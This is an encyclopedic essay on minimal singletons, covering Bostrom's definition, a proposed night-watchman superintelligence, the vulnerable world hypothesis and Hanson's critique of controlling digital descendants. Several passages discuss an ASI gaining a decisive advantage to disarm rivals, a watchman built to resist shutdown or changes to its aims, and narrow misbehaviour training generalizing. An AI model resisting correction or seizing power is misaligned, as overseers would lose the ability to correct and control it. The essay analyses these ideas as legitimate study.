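# Minimal Singletons: How Little Global Control a Single Highest Authority Needs

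## What a singleton is and what would make one minimal

A singleton is a world order with a single decision-making agency at its highest level. The philosopher Nick Bostrom was using the word by 1998, and it has since become a standard term among people who think about the long-term future, advanced AI and the risk of human extinction. A world state that nobody could overthrow would be a singleton, as would a machine intelligence too powerful for any army or rival machine to defeat. A singleton need not run everything, though the word tends to suggest one that does. A *minimal singleton* would act in only a few fields, for instance by stopping world wars and engineered plagues, and would leave all other matters to the governments, firms and people beneath it. The debate is about how few those fields could be, and whether an agency with that much power would, or should, stay within them.

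### Bostrom's definition

In *What is a Singleton?* (2005), Bostrom took the word from set theory, where a singleton is a set with exactly one member. By his definition, the agency at the top can both prevent any threat, internal or external, to its own existence and supremacy, and exert effective control over the major features of its domain, "including taxation and territorial allocation".

Both powers are abilities, so an agency that could put down every challenge would fully satisfy the definition even if it never had to. The definition requires a single agency only "at the highest level", so thousands of states, companies and churches could still make their own decisions within a singleton, as long as none of them could overturn the agency at the top. Bostrom compares a singleton to a liberal democratic state, which contains an enormous variety of people pursuing largely unrelated goals.

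Whether an agency counts as a singleton also depends on who else is within reach. Bostrom allows that many singletons could exist in one universe if they were too far apart to affect one another. But a government of the whole Earth would not be a singleton if there were independent space colonies or an alien civilization nearby. An institution could therefore stop being a singleton without any change in its own laws, for example if a colony on Mars became independent of it.

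A singleton could take many forms, including a democratic world republic or a world dictatorship. A friendly superintelligent machine would qualify if no other entity could threaten its existence or thwart its plans. So would a human mind that was uploaded to a computer, became superintelligent and came to dominate the world. Bostrom's *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004) also lists a stable alliance of leading powers.

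Some possible singletons have no ruler. If all sufficiently advanced cultures came to hold the same basic values, those values and everybody who held them would together be an "agency" in Bostrom's broad sense. A self-enforcing moral code could also be a singleton. Bostrom explains that such a code might spread if its followers must treat one another better than outsiders. Once enough people follow it and can check who else does, an outsider gains by joining, and eventually everybody may join. Even a universally adopted code would be a singleton only if it prescribed enough to produce coordinated, goal-directed behaviour across world society, which a rule of politeness presumably would not.

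The concept is wider than that of world government, since a singleton may have no government in it. It is also more demanding in one respect, since a limited world government may be too weak to count as a singleton. Bostrom describes the League of Nations and the United Nations as the two most ambitious attempts so far at limited forms of world government, but neither came near to being a singleton, because neither could have stopped a great power from walking out or going to war. On Bostrom's account, all singletons share the ability to solve global coordination problems such as arms races. They need not have good aims. LessWrong's *Singleton*, a wiki entry on an online forum that hosted much of the early discussion of AI risk, points out that a singleton need not even support a civilization and might obliterate the one it took over.

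Bostrom took some years to arrive at his definition of a singleton. In the mailing-list message *Re: SI: Singleton and programming*, Bostrom (1998) wrote that he was still looking for a really good one. He said the concept "does not imply a unity of mind", since a singleton could have one mind or contain many independent ones, including human minds. The concept had more to do with global efficiency. He contrasted it with a scenario by the economist Robin Hanson in which competing colonists race through space and burn up the resources they find. Bostrom thought this could not be a singleton because it would be globally wasteful. He left open what goals a singleton would pursue efficiently, but one he mentioned was letting humans and their successors pursue their own goals without coercion.

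The 2005 definition leaves more room than the 1998 remarks for a singleton that does very little, because it depends only on what the agency is able to do. If efficiency is the mark of a singleton, as in the 1998 remarks, an agency that stood by while its inhabitants wasted the galaxy would hardly count as one. Under the 2005 definition it would count, provided that it could have stopped them.

### Four meanings of "limited"

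People who call for a limited singleton can mean different things by "limited". They may mean that its *scope* is narrow, as when an agency governs weapons but not schools, wages or marriage. They may mean that it intrudes little on the matters it does govern. A yearly inspection of each biology laboratory is much less intrusive than a camera over every bench, though the scope is the same. They may mean a limit on its *capability*, which is what it could do if it chose, whatever its mandate says. Or they may mean that it seldom does what it is able and entitled to do.

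*A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future*, an essay by an AI alignment researcher, proposes a highest authority with a narrow mandate. A leading power, or a coalition of leading powers, would build an artificial superintelligence (ASI), an AI far more capable than humans in nearly every field, and limit its mandate to keeping world peace. The name comes from political theory, where the philosopher Robert Nozick popularized the idea of a night-watchman state that protects people from violence and theft, preserves its own monopoly on force and does nothing else.

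This ASI would have a narrow scope. It would stop invasions, genocides and large-scale bioterrorism, but leave an ordinary murder to the national police. It would rarely use force. If it saw Russia preparing to invade Poland, it would tell Russia that the invasion was going to fail, and only if Russia went ahead would it destroy the weapons, without injuring anybody. The researcher wants minimally intrusive surveillance and guesses that this will suffice even against bioterrorists. But the night watchman would intrude heavily on companies that build AI. It would either forbid any training run that might produce a rival or audit the result, perhaps with extensive oversight of the training itself. Its capability would have no limit. It would be by far the most capable AI in the world and would keep improving itself.

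The night watchman rarely needs to use force because it is enormously capable. A warning to Russia is enough only because Russia knows what would happen if it ignored the warning. A weaker night watchman would have to fight more often, and might lose. A singleton limited in all four senses at once may therefore be impossible.

The scope is also less settled than "world peace" suggests. The essay gives the night watchman the further duties of stopping premature claims to space, keeping AI-enforced authoritarianism from becoming permanent, and preventing extortion in negotiations between countries. Each of these seems likely to draw it further into politics than guarding borders would.

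The United Nations has roughly the opposite profile. It has bodies for health, food, refugees, culture and much else, but very little power to compel a strong state to do anything. When Bostrom speaks of a limited form of world government, the limit that stands out is on capability. People call a singleton minimal, however, because its scope is small. It cannot be weak, though it may also intrude lightly and act seldom.

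### Why a singleton that does little must be able to do much

Bostrom's definition requires a singleton to be capable of effective control over taxation and territorial allocation, even if it never uses that power. These are among the most far-reaching things a state does. An authority with effective control over them could set the income of every government beneath it and redraw every border.

Dropping the phrase about taxes and territory from the definition changes little, because a singleton that can prevent any threat to its supremacy still needs some control over wealth and territory. Shorter versions of the definition do leave the phrase out, including the one in LessWrong's entry and the one quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025), a survey of expert opinion. A *rival power* is any agent or coalition that could defeat, escape or replace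 the singleton. Rival powers grow out of wealth, territory, population and technology. If one province doubled its factories every year, and the singleton could not tax it, inspect it or fence it in, the province would eventually be able to defy the singleton unless the singleton grew as fast. An agency with no control over wealth or land would therefore keep its position only as long as nobody beneath it became strong.

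The central difficulty is that a minimal singleton must have very broad powers but use them very narrowly, and nobody outside it can force it to keep doing so. A court or parliament strong enough to force it would either be part of the singleton or threaten its supremacy, and a singleton can by definition prevent such threats. Limits are still possible, but they have to be part of how the singleton makes its own decisions. Bostrom allows, for example, that its inhabitants or their elected representatives could decide its goals. He also remarks that a singleton could be "a rather minimalist structure", but adds that it would keep the capacity to intervene later.

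A *core function* is a task that a singleton must perform itself, either to remain a singleton or to prevent an existential catastrophe. Much of the disagreement about minimal singletons is over how many core functions there are.

### Existential threats, rivals and black balls

An *existential threat* is something that could cause human extinction or permanently destroy most of humanity's potential. The second half of this definition comes from *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom, 2012), which counts permanent stagnation as an existential catastrophe even if humanity survives. Bostrom's examples of how this might happen include a stable global regime that blocks further technological change. A singleton could therefore be an existential threat itself as well as a guard against others.

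A rival power is most dangerous when it has a *decisive strategic advantage*, a lead in technology and other resources large enough to allow complete world domination. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) describes a possible example, in which the first project to develop ASI might be able to automate more than 99% of the economy, disarm every other military without bloodshed, and stop anybody else from developing ASI by sabotage, persuasion or force. The note calls this speculative but plausible, and argues that such a project could become a world government in practice without being given that role. Amadori and colleagues explain why some people expect something similar. On this reasoning, once AI systems do AI research, a small lead grows by itself until the leader can easily neutralize its opponents and then maintain an unassailable world order.

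A decisive strategic advantage is a position that one actor holds over the others, whereas a singleton is an order that the actor could use that position to create. It might choose not to create one. Forethought mentions that the leading project could give power back, for example by publishing its models for everyone to use. A singleton could also come about by agreement, perhaps after a terrible war, without any party having been able to dominate the rest.

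Some dangers can arise without a rival power. Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), compares invention to drawing balls from an urn, most of them white (beneficial) and some grey (mixed or moderately harmful). A *black ball* is a technology that by default destroys the civilization that discovers it. For example, he asks what would have happened if anybody could have set off a nuclear explosion with a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. Bostrom does not claim that the urn contains a black ball, but he thinks it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it doesn't.

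"By default" refers to the *semi-anarchic default condition*, his term for the present world order. States cannot police their territory well enough to stop every individual or small group from doing what almost everyone abhors. No reliable mechanism solves global coordination problems when vital security interests are at stake. And people's motives vary so much that a few would destroy civilization even if doing so badly harmed them.

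Two details of Bostrom's argument affect how small a singleton could be. He counts civilization as devastated if 15% of the world's population dies or global GDP falls by more than half for over a decade, which is well short of extinction. A singleton that guarded against every disaster of that size would have to do more than one that guarded only against existential threats. He also holds that a general ability to deal with inventions like the easy nuclear bomb would require ubiquitous, real-time surveillance worldwide. If he is right, a singleton with only one function could intrude on daily life more than any government has.

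People who accept these terms still disagree about what sort of singleton, if any, to want. Some think a few core functions are enough, and that an authority could block existential threats and rival powers without making governments, markets and ways of life less diverse. Others think a singleton must do more than keep the peace, because slow competition among agents who follow every rule could still destroy most of what makes the future worth having. Others want no singleton of any size, because they think an authority that no one can challenge exposes all of civilization to a single failure.

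## The case that a few functions are enough

People who think a few functions are enough argue that some authority must be able to stop the disasters that states cannot prevent on their own, but that this does not justify letting it decide what schools teach or how high taxes should be. Some add that rival governments are more likely to accept an authority if it has few duties.

### An enforcer that people hardly notice

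In 2005, Bostrom imagined such an authority as a superintelligent machine whose presence would be "virtually undetectable" in people's day-to-day dealings. It could act merely as "a subtle enforcer of certain background conditions", for instance by guaranteeing security or carrying out a few other minimal tasks of government.

Bostrom argues that a singleton need not keep growing as governments tend to. He regards micromanagement and a tendency to expand one's own powers as habits of large human bureaucracies, and a singleton need not be a bureaucracy. Some singletons would have these habits and others might not. He adds that a superintelligent singleton might even increase the diversity beneath it if that helped it achieve its goals. These arguments support the possibility of a minimal singleton, but they give little indication of how likely a real one, built by governments or companies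 under pressure, would be to stay minimal.

A year earlier Bostrom had argued that a singleton need not prohibit novelty and experimentation, because it would be powerful enough to intervene later if some developments "turned malignant". A weak authority has to act earlier. For example, a government that could not defeat a private army of ten thousand has to ban one of a hundred, while a government that could easily disband either can wait to see what the smaller army does.

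Waiting is safe only if the danger can be seen in time. A new religion or a new kind of company would probably give years of warning. But if a blogger posted a simple way for anybody to turn a laboratory's result into a weapon of mass destruction, Bostrom wrote in 2019, there could be only hours or days to impose controls, far too little time to start building them. A singleton that relied on intervening late would therefore have to watch some things constantly, even if it almost never acted. The singleton Bostrom argued for in 2004 also had a large task, steering future evolution. By calling it minimalist, he meant that it need not significantly disrupt its inhabitants' lives, not that its scope was small.

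### The capacities a vulnerable world would need

*The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* is the better source for narrow scope. In it, Bostrom lists the global capacities that the threat of black balls gives us reason to want: preventing wars between great powers, suppressing arms races in weapons of mass destruction, regulating the development and use of potential black-ball technologies, and managing the very worst tragedies of the commons, in which each party gains by damaging something that all share. In all these cases, a failure to coordinate could devastate civilization. Bostrom says the capacity need not extend to making states cooperate on "a host of other issues", which presumably include most of what international organizations now discuss.

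His examples show what the authority would do. In "safe first strike", a technology gives states strong incentives to attack first, though all would be better off if none did. A global authority could order every state to dismantle its weapons and then inspect as intrusively as necessary, or it could keep an arsenal of its own in case somebody cheated. In "worse global warming", some states are inclined to leave costly emissions cuts to others, and the authority could compel each to do its part.

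Bostrom's argument supports a similarly narrow kind of policing inside each state, one that can suppress, with extreme reliability, activities that a very large supermajority strongly disapproves of. It does not support a world police that enforces contested morals.

But even a few functions can require the global authority to interfere deeply in a country's internal affairs. Suppose that a single malicious use of some biotechnology could kill billions. Then every state would have to monitor its citizens or find some other nearly perfect safeguard, and one state that refused would endanger all the rest. A state might refuse because its constitution guarantees privacy. Bostrom compares such a state, however well its institutions work otherwise, to a failed state that shelters pirates and terrorists. The global authority would have to overrule that state's constitution on this point. People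 who want a minimal singleton so that different constitutions can survive under it may find that hard to accept.

Bostrom also leaves open whether the authority would be legitimate. His argument allows for a single superpower so dominant that it could impose a rescue scheme on everybody else in an emergency. He grants that a world government captured by a pernicious ideology or a special interest group might never allow the experiments that could reveal a better way, but he says that weighing such dangers against the benefits is outside the scope of the paper. He has shown that one powerful reason for global authority supports giving it only a few capacities, but not that an authority with those capacities would stop there.

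### The night watchman and its duties

*A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* turns the idea into a plan for a particular scenario. In this scenario, the United States and China are racing to build ASI, and the conflict is escalating. AI systems are expected to go from assisting human decision-makers to superintelligence within a year or two. People have more or less solved alignment, meaning they can train AI systems they trust to pursue the intended aims.

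Even that world would be dangerous. If many people had access to powerful AI, small groups could commit acts of bioterrorism. If only a few had it, a state that was falling behind might start a nuclear war to stop an enemy from gaining a decisive strategic advantage. The researcher therefore makes "existential security" the first priority, which means preventing major catastrophes and not forfeiting much of the value of the long-term future, for example by permanently locking in bad values or a bad system of government. Protecting that long-term value requires the watchman to do considerably more than prevent catastrophes.

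A treaty between the United States and China might establish the watchman. The major powers would first negotiate a written specification of its duties. They would then need enough access to the training process to verify that the AI followed the specification and that nobody had built in a backdoor. The researcher is optimistic about a deal and cites the American Constitution, whose framers disagreed about the slave trade and representation but preferred a wide range of compromises to no union. The precedent is only partly reassuring, because the compromise over slavery lasted some seventy years and ended in a civil war. A night watchman might well have prevented that war and thereby kept the compromise over slavery in place.

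The watchman might at first need forces from the powers to keep the peace, and the powers might have to write exceptions into its specification. The researcher would ideally like China not to invade Taiwan, but China might not sign without an explicit exception for Taiwan.

The watchman would also have to observe the world, and Drexler (2024), in *Security without dystopia*, suggests how its surveillance might stay narrow. Under what he calls structured transparency, filters and limits on queries, redaction of records and automated searches for particular patterns would pick out bioterrorism or rogue AI without exposing everybody's private life. In the comments on the night-watchman essay, one reader points out that operators can wipe an AI inspector's memory of everything except the official report, which they can't do with a human inspector. Another replies that people would have no reason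 to trust the claim that the searches were only for bioweapons, and that the precedent would tempt somebody to use them for other things. The second reader allows that a transparent enough AI might ease that distrust, but it would have to be transparent to the people under surveillance as well as to the powers that built it.

Besides policing rival ASIs, the watchman would keep improving itself so that it could permit more capable AI beneath it. It might earn the resources for this by taking part ethically in the world economy. This is an odd role for a minimal authority, because by far the most capable agent in the world would be buying and selling in markets it is supposed to leave alone. The watchman would also resist attempts to shut it down or change its aims, except through procedures its founders had agreed in advance.

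The remaining duties have less to do with peace. One concerns claims to space. The researcher imagines that in 1700 England gave the other major powers its parts of Canada in exchange for the whole Milky Way outside the Earth. We should regard such a treaty as illegitimate today, because the powers of 1700 did not speak for later generations and had no idea how much they were giving up. Similarly, if Singapore now bought a large part of the reachable universe and launched probes to settle it, the watchman should stop the probes. The other duties concern early lock-in, such as permanent AI-enforced authoritarianism, and underhanded negotiation. The essay's example of underhanded negotiation is the United States telling Muslim countries that Americans will draw pictures of Muhammad unless those countries sign a deal.

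### Interpretation, amendment and variants

No specification would cover every case, so somebody has to interpret it. The researcher suggests a body like a court, staffed by humans, AIs or humans with AI assistance. The specification could instead tell the watchman to simulate a chosen panel of people and do what they would agree on, or to work out a fair bargain among the world powers, weighted by their power. These methods could give very different answers. For example, a bargain weighted by power would probably do little for Taiwan, while a panel of independent jurists might protect it.

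A consensus of the major powers could change the watchman's duties or retire the watchman. The rules for amendment should not name the United States or China, since they may not matter in a hundred years. Naming them could have the same effect as an old treaty that still gave great power to the Vatican. The essay does not settle who would decide which powers count as major, though under a consensus rule each country that counted would have a veto.

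The researcher sees the watchman as transitional. Countries might later form a world government, which the watchman would allow as long as nobody was coerced, and that government could decide what to do with the Sun's energy. In an interview with Wiblin, the philosopher Will MacAskill argues that philosophers' utopias quickly come to look dystopian. He recommends aiming instead for what he calls viatopia, a state from which society can steer itself towards something truly good. A night watchman is one candidate for such a state. Its designer wants it to do so little so that the big decisions can wait for people who are wiser and safer.

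If nobody trusts a single system, several could share the work. One might guard against biological threats, another against unsafe AI, and a third might mediate between countries. Or one system could choose the actions, a second could check that they fell within the mandate, and a third could carry them out. Alternatively, a Chinese watchman could oversee the United States and its allies while an American one oversaw everybody else. But the American system might try to stop an invasion of Taiwan while the Chinese system tried to stop the American one. Without some way to settle such a dispute, the pair would not be a singleton. A watchman that could use only diplomacy would not be a singleton either.

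If people do not fully trust AI, the researcher would fall back on a conventional treaty that lets the major actors build more powerful systems gradually while verifying each other's training. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, proposes a stricter treaty that would halt dangerous advances in AI and preserve access to current, safe applications. Its mandate is narrower than the watchman's, and enforcing it would not require a superintelligence. But states would remain the highest authorities, and a powerful one might withdraw.

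All of these treaties require great powers to cooperate. After writing the essay, the researcher learned that Eric Drexler and David Dalrymple had thought about a very similar idea in 2022, under essentially the same name. But in *Alignment with Awakening* (2026), an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, Dalrymple argues that global coordination around the safe use of AI is no longer plausible. He looks instead to aligned AI systems that might form defensive coalitions. If he is right, one country or company with a decisive lead could still launch a night watchman alone, but it would lack the consent meant to make it acceptable.

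### What counts as peace

Several readers of *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* doubt that "keeping the peace" is a clear enough instruction. One asks what the watchman should do if China sent police officers to Taiwan to arrest people. This would be ordinary law enforcement if Taiwan is part of China and an invasion if it is not, so the watchman cannot decide which it is without taking a side in the dispute. The libertarian night-watchman state has the same problem, because it must determine who owns a piece of land before it can identify whether a squatter or the person evicting him is the aggressor.

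One reply is that the founders can settle the foreseeable cases in the specification and leave the rest to the interpreters. That seems workable, but it concedes that a watchman has to enforce a particular map, and that whoever draws the map makes major political decisions before the watchman has done anything.

The same reader asks whether the watchman would intervene, or allow others to, if a state massacred a regional ethnic group that then tried to secede. The essay partly answers this by counting genocide among the catastrophes the watchman should prevent, but it gives no rule for secession or for oppression that falls short of genocide. Vietnam's invasion of Cambodia, which began in December 1978, overthrew the Khmer Rouge while they were killing their own people in enormous numbers. A watchman that only stopped invasions would have protected the Khmer Rouge, while one that stopped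 the killing itself would have needed to monitor events inside Cambodia and overrule its government.

Another reader doubts that any major nation would give up invasion as a last resort. The advocate can answer that the alternative is a race each nation might lose, though this will persuade only those who are not confident of winning. A third commenter observes that powerful states have rarely deferred to impartial judges, even though people with little stake in a case can be found. States could already make strong commitments, and the commenter thinks they mostly don't because they don't know what they want to commit to. The one large gain from an ASI might be that it would implement commitments impartially, using its surveillance only for the agreed purpose.

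Whether even a watchman with only a few functions would work depends on its character. Researchers have found that training a model in one narrow kind of bad behaviour can make it behave badly in general, and another commenter infers from this that values tend to come in bundles. A watchman trained to be good at its job would probably acquire goals beyond the job, so the powers could not count on its neutrality. The commenter concludes that some division of labour among several systems would be necessary.

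### Which duties the aim requires

One critic of the essay argues that if extinction is a real danger, nobody should also ask an ASI to settle international conflicts, and if it isn't, we should give the ASI much more ambitious goals. The first claim is too hasty because a war between great powers could itself devastate civilization, as Bostrom recognizes in his list. The critic also ignores the reason for modest goals, which is that people do not yet agree on what the ambitious ones should be. But the critic is right that the list includes items that security does not require.

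Another commenter had independently thought of a "Guardian AI" that would intervene only to prevent the creation of other powerful self-improving AIs. The commenter would probably also have it prevent self-replicating weapons (bioweapons and perhaps one day nanotechnology), since preventing human extinction seems to require it, but thinks the trouble starts with general peacekeeping.

That seems roughly the right place to draw the line. Any singleton must block rivals and protect its own integrity, or it will not remain one. If it aims to prevent existential catastrophe, it must also stop weapons that could kill most of humanity and wars in which somebody might use them. A border war between two poor countries without such weapons could be terrible, but it would not threaten the species, so a singleton devoted purely to existential security could allow it. Few advocates would want that. When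 they ask for peace in general, they are asking for a humanitarian good in addition to survival, and that raises the disputes over secession and oppression.

The duties about space and lock-in come from the second half of existential security, which is not forfeiting the future. On Bostrom's definition, a permanent world dictatorship would be an existential catastrophe, but a permanent dictatorship in one country would not be unless it spread. A watchman that prevented a national dictatorship anyway would be judging how countries govern themselves, and the plan needs the signatures of some governments that are already authoritarian. The critic with the dilemma thinks the duty about space is unnecessary. Spain and Portugal frequently renegotiated the Treaty of Tordesillas, which divided newly discovered lands between them, and almost everybody else ignored it. An absurd claim to the galaxy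 would presumably be ignored too. This argument is persuasive about claims on paper but much less so about probes, because settlers who have already arrived are hard to ignore and might become a rival power.

The ban on underhanded negotiation has the weakest connection to the aim, because dropping it would not make extinction more likely. Most bargaining uses leverage, as the critic says, and an insulting drawing is not an act of war. Enforcing the ban would mean supervising most of diplomacy, even if a watchman that bans war perhaps owes the world some attention to the threats that remain.

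A list can grow this way even when its author tries to keep it short. Scott Alexander's thought experiment *Archipelago and Atomic Communitarianism* (2014) imagines a wizard who gives any group of like-minded people a ship and an island where they can live by their own rules. A government called UniGov bans war between the islands, restrains pollution that harms other islands, and stops communities from broadcasting unwanted media at one another. It also guarantees that anybody can leave for free. Since a child may not know that leaving is possible, UniGov imposes strict laws on child-rearing and sends a teacher to every child. It may also tax people who benefit from one island's expensive schools and then move somewhere cheaper. Alexander grants that the measures for children and the taxes are exceptions, but he still calls UniGov "the perfect minarchist night watchman state". The critical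 post *Why I think Archipelago is the worst post on Slate Star Codex* describes it as a government that solves all problems that arise.

UniGov's extra duties mostly protect communities from one another or individuals from their own communities, and they have little to do with survival. People who want a minimal singleton often want it to provide both security and freedom, but freedom requires far more functions. A guarantee that every community may live as it likes conflicts with a guarantee that every person may, so an authority that gives both will have to regulate where one limits the other.

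*Urgent Coordination Problems Require Narrow Mandates*, an essay that admires Alexander's scheme, argues that such growth should be resisted, and that the more urgently the world needs a central authority, the narrower its mandate should be. Its example is the International Atomic Energy Agency, which works to prevent the spread of nuclear weapons. The essay argues that if activists used the agency to promote feminism in Iran, its credibility would collapse, and Iran would get nuclear weapons without becoming feminist. This is a good reason for a narrow mandate while the authority depends on cooperation, as the atomic agency depends on governments to let its inspectors in. A night watchman would need governments' consent to be created, but once it was more powerful than all of them together, it would no longer lose anything by overreaching.

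## The case that a singleton must do more than keep the peace

In *The Future of Human Evolution*, Bostrom asked who would come to run a civilization that never suffered a sudden catastrophe such as a war or plague. He feared that lawful competition might select for the wrong kinds of beings. He argued that evolution's past improvements are weak evidence that it will keep improving things, partly because observers would see a run of successes in their past even if life had died out early on 99.9% of the planets where it began.

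### How peaceful competition could go wrong

In a scenario that Bostrom calls "The Mindless Outsourcers", people upload themselves and become *digital minds*, which run on computer hardware and can make exact copies of themselves. They can also buy parts of their thinking. An upload stops doing its own arithmetic because a firm rents out a better arithmetic module. Later it hires one module to put its thoughts into words and another to scan its goals and manage its assets. Uploads who insist on doing their own thinking are less efficient, so others gradually outcompete them. In the end the economy may consist of modules, or vast colonies of them, with nobody conscious anywhere, even though such a society could be far richer and cleverer than ours.

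In "All-Work-And-No-Fun" the workers stay conscious, but the ones who prosper do only repetitive drudgery, perhaps to improve the eighth decimal of some measure of output. Bostrom calls the losers in both scenarios *eudaemonic agents*, conscious beings who still care about things like humour, love, art and games for their own sake.

Bostrom argues that play and music need not be useful now just because evolution gave them to us, since human tastes already fit the present environment badly. A man who wanted as many offspring as possible would donate to every sperm bank that accepted him, but few men do. Many displays that look useless, such as the peacock's tail, survive because they are signals of quality that are hard to fake. Digital minds might not need such signals, because they might not reproduce sexually and an auditor could inspect them directly, much as a lender now asks for bank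 statements and ignores a borrower's expensive watch.

Eudaemonic agents could lose such a competition without dying out. Suppose they own 99% of the world's wealth and increase it by 2% a year, because they spend part of their income on enjoying themselves, while agents who reinvest everything manage 3%. After about 470 years the two groups are equally rich. After a thousand years the eudaemonic agents own little more than half a percent, although nobody has taken anything from them and their wealth has grown some 400 million times. Wealth cannot grow like that forever. Once resources run short, a tiny share is a tiny amount, and Bostrom would count the rest of the resources as a huge lost opportunity even if the eudaemonic agents survived.

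### Changing which traits succeed

Preventing non-eudaemonic agents from arising would be difficult. Digital minds could catch copying errors by checking each copy against the original, but agents also change when they learn, mature, add new capacities or swap modules, and Bostrom doubts that anyone could foresee all the results. To stop every such change, a society would have to ban experiment and stay fixed, which he thinks undesirable in itself. Prevention would also come too late, because some people alive now would gladly copy themselves and give up leisure to get ahead, and he sees no practical and ethical way to remove them from the population.

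Bostrom therefore proposes to change which traits succeed. Laws and customs help determine who prospers, so a society could arrange them to favour eudaemonic agents. He prefers taxing the outsourcing of thought and subsidizing eudaemonic minds to banning outsourcing, which would be wasteful because modules may do many jobs best. In the example above, a yearly tax of just under 1% on the wealth of the agents who reinvest everything would reduce their growth to 2% and hold the shares steady. Harmless non-eudaemonic agents could stay, and robots that owned property but felt nothing might enlarge the economy enough to leave eudaemonic agents better off. Bostrom also mentions restricting what non-eudaemonic entities may own and prohibiting the creation of agents with psychopathic tendencies.

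Such a tax works only if every power imposes it. A country that taxed its most productive agents would fall behind one that did not, and would eventually have to repeal the tax or become insignificant. If it foresaw this, it might repeal the tax at once. A singleton has no outside competitors, so it could accept some inefficiency indefinitely. Bostrom concludes that only a singleton could control evolution.

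A world government might prevent what Assadi, in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, calls an evolutionary future, one that competition drives in a direction almost nobody would have chosen. But it doesn't seem to be the only possible protection. Strong coordination among independent powers might also work. In the 1970s, for example, the fishers of Alanya in Turkey agreed to rotate through numbered fishing spots and enforced the rota themselves. Defence might also become so much easier than attack that a community could ignore its competitors, as some hunter-gatherers on remote islands could before farming peoples learned to cross oceans. On Assadi's reasoning, the chance of an evolutionary future is at least the chance that all three protections fail. If each had a 60% chance of failing, given that the ones before it had failed, that minimum would be about 22%.

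### Why markets might not protect what people value

Bostrom gives three reasons to doubt that people who want eudaemonic agents to exist can simply pay for them. First, property rights may fail, whether through a coup, many small thefts or laws that favour the powerful. Eudaemonic agents are less productive, so they would probably lose more this way than they gained. Even perfect enforcement would not cover resources that nobody owns yet, most of which are in space. Second, values may drift. If eudaemonic agents sometimes turn into something else, or have children who do, the type shrinks unless just as many agents change in the other direction. Third, the long-run survival of eudaemonic life may be a public good. A million people might all want it, but each would see that their own contribution makes almost no difference, so nobody would pay.

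The public-good argument concerns only the wish that *other* agents should live well. People who want to go on living good lives themselves, and own enough to do so, need no subsidy. Drift is harder to answer, because somebody who has stopped caring about music will not spend money to start caring again.

### A core function or a separate aim?

In the same part of the paper where he says a singleton could be minimalist, Bostrom says an alliance of powers could be stable only if it regulated its domestic affairs to prevent any internal challenge to its constitution. This would "presumably" involve separate tax codes for eudaemonic and non-eudaemonic agents, and perhaps a ban on creating the most dangerous types of agent.

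Separate tax codes for different kinds of mind would require the tax office to find out what kind of mind each taxpayer has. It would need a test for consciousness to tax unconscious agents, and researchers do not agree on one. It would need to know which thoughts each agent had bought to tax outsourcing. Taxpayers would also have an incentive to pass as eudaemonic. Hanson (2021), in *On Evolved Values*, predicts that if a strong world government decided who could reproduce and how, selection would favour those who gained influence over that government. The tax might similarly favour agents who are good at lobbying.

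Steering selection might count as a core function because it supports stability or existential security. Bostrom appeals to stability, but the strength of that reason depends on what the singleton is made of. The alliance he describes consists of agents who are subject to selection, so if its members change character over the generations, its constitution may change too. A world democracy would have the same problem if most of its voters became copies of the hardest workers. But the agents beneath a night-watchman ASI do not elect it. If it preserved its own goals and kept enough resources to stay ahead, it could preside indefinitely over an economy of mindless modules. Its stability would require it to stop agents that might become rivals, but not to ensure that anyone enjoyed things like music.

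The argument from existential catastrophe is stronger. A world permanently without conscious beings would destroy humanity's potential as thoroughly as extinction, so an authority responsible for existential security could not ignore competition that was leading to such a world. The All-Work-And-No-Fun scenario is less clear, because people disagree about how bad a life of contented drudgery would be, and an authority that taxed it would be enforcing one answer. Preventing the disappearance of conscious life therefore looks like a core function, provided the threat is real, while promoting particular kinds of good life is a separate aim.

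A singleton might not have to do either straight away. In the worked example, the eudaemonic share takes about 330 years to fall from 99% to 80%. A singleton that could measure the decline, and whose own values had not drifted, could leave taxes alone for centuries before stepping in. It would have far less time if digital minds copied themselves every few days.

### Hanson's case against controlling descendants

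Hanson largely accepts the prediction about selection but rejects the remedy. In *Evolved Preferences* (1997) he was already asking whether our descendants would want what we want. In *On Evolved Values* he goes further than Bostrom and predicts that, if evolution continues long enough, descendants of any kind will know plainly that what they value is having more descendants. He thinks only a strong, civilization-wide government could prevent this, by stopping evolution or slowing it to a crawl. He considers this not worth the risk that a static civilization in a changing universe would slowly rot. In *Will World Government Rot?* (2021) he points to empires, which seem to rise and fall consistently, and to the nuclear industry, where strong regulation greatly raised costs. These concerns count against freezing society, which Bostrom also rejects, but less against a tax that leaves agents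 free to experiment.

Hanson also objects on moral grounds. In *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (Quillette, 2023), he argues that most of what humans pass on is now culture, and that we are giving AIs ours, including laughter, friendship, law and liberty. He therefore considers them our descendants and thinks they should be free to choose what they become. He compares holding them back for humanity's sake to forbidding anyone to leave Earth because people in space might one day outnumber those at home. In *Cultural Drift Of Digital Minds*, he adds that human cultures are probably already drifting into dysfunction because too little selection acts on them, and that falling fertility is one symptom. Digital minds could multiply until their wages fell to subsistence, and the resulting selection might correct the drift. He argues that strict control over their values could amount to slavery and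 would prolong the drift until the digital minds revolted.

The comparison with space assumes that conscious beings will inherit the future. Settlers on Mars would be conscious, however odd their customs, but the modules in Bostrom's scenario would not be. Hanson's two arguments are also in tension. If selection eventually leaves descendants who value only having more descendants, the laughter and friendship we give the first AIs may last only as a means to that end.

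Hanson seems to mind this less than most people would. Lantz's *Tales from the Drift Wars* presents an exchange in which a speaker called Katja is willing to enjoy different foods but does not want to lose the underlying value of having food one likes. When Hanson asks for an example of a worrying change, Katja suggests AIs that just want to make a profit, and he answers that people already want that. But people also want other things, and Bostrom worries about losing those. Hanson does not think that selection has been gentle, either. In October 2026, he wrote on his blog, *Overcoming Bias*, that civilizations may keep rising and falling unless we find ways to drive adaptation "besides mass death and fragmentation".

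### Would peace and property be enough?

Hanson proposes relying on law rather than controlling values. In *Seek Peace, Not Values* (2010), he notes that trade, contracts and treaties already keep the peace between people who share few values. He wants humans and AIs to rely on the same institutions, with as few formal distinctions between the two as possible. Because interest rates have long been high and wages are well above subsistence, he thinks modest savings today could support many surviving descendants if property stays secure. In *Chalmers Reply #2*, he suggests that older generations could also pay younger ones to preserve particular loyalties. Descendants would hesitate to break such contracts because doing so might cause the whole order built on contract law to collapse.

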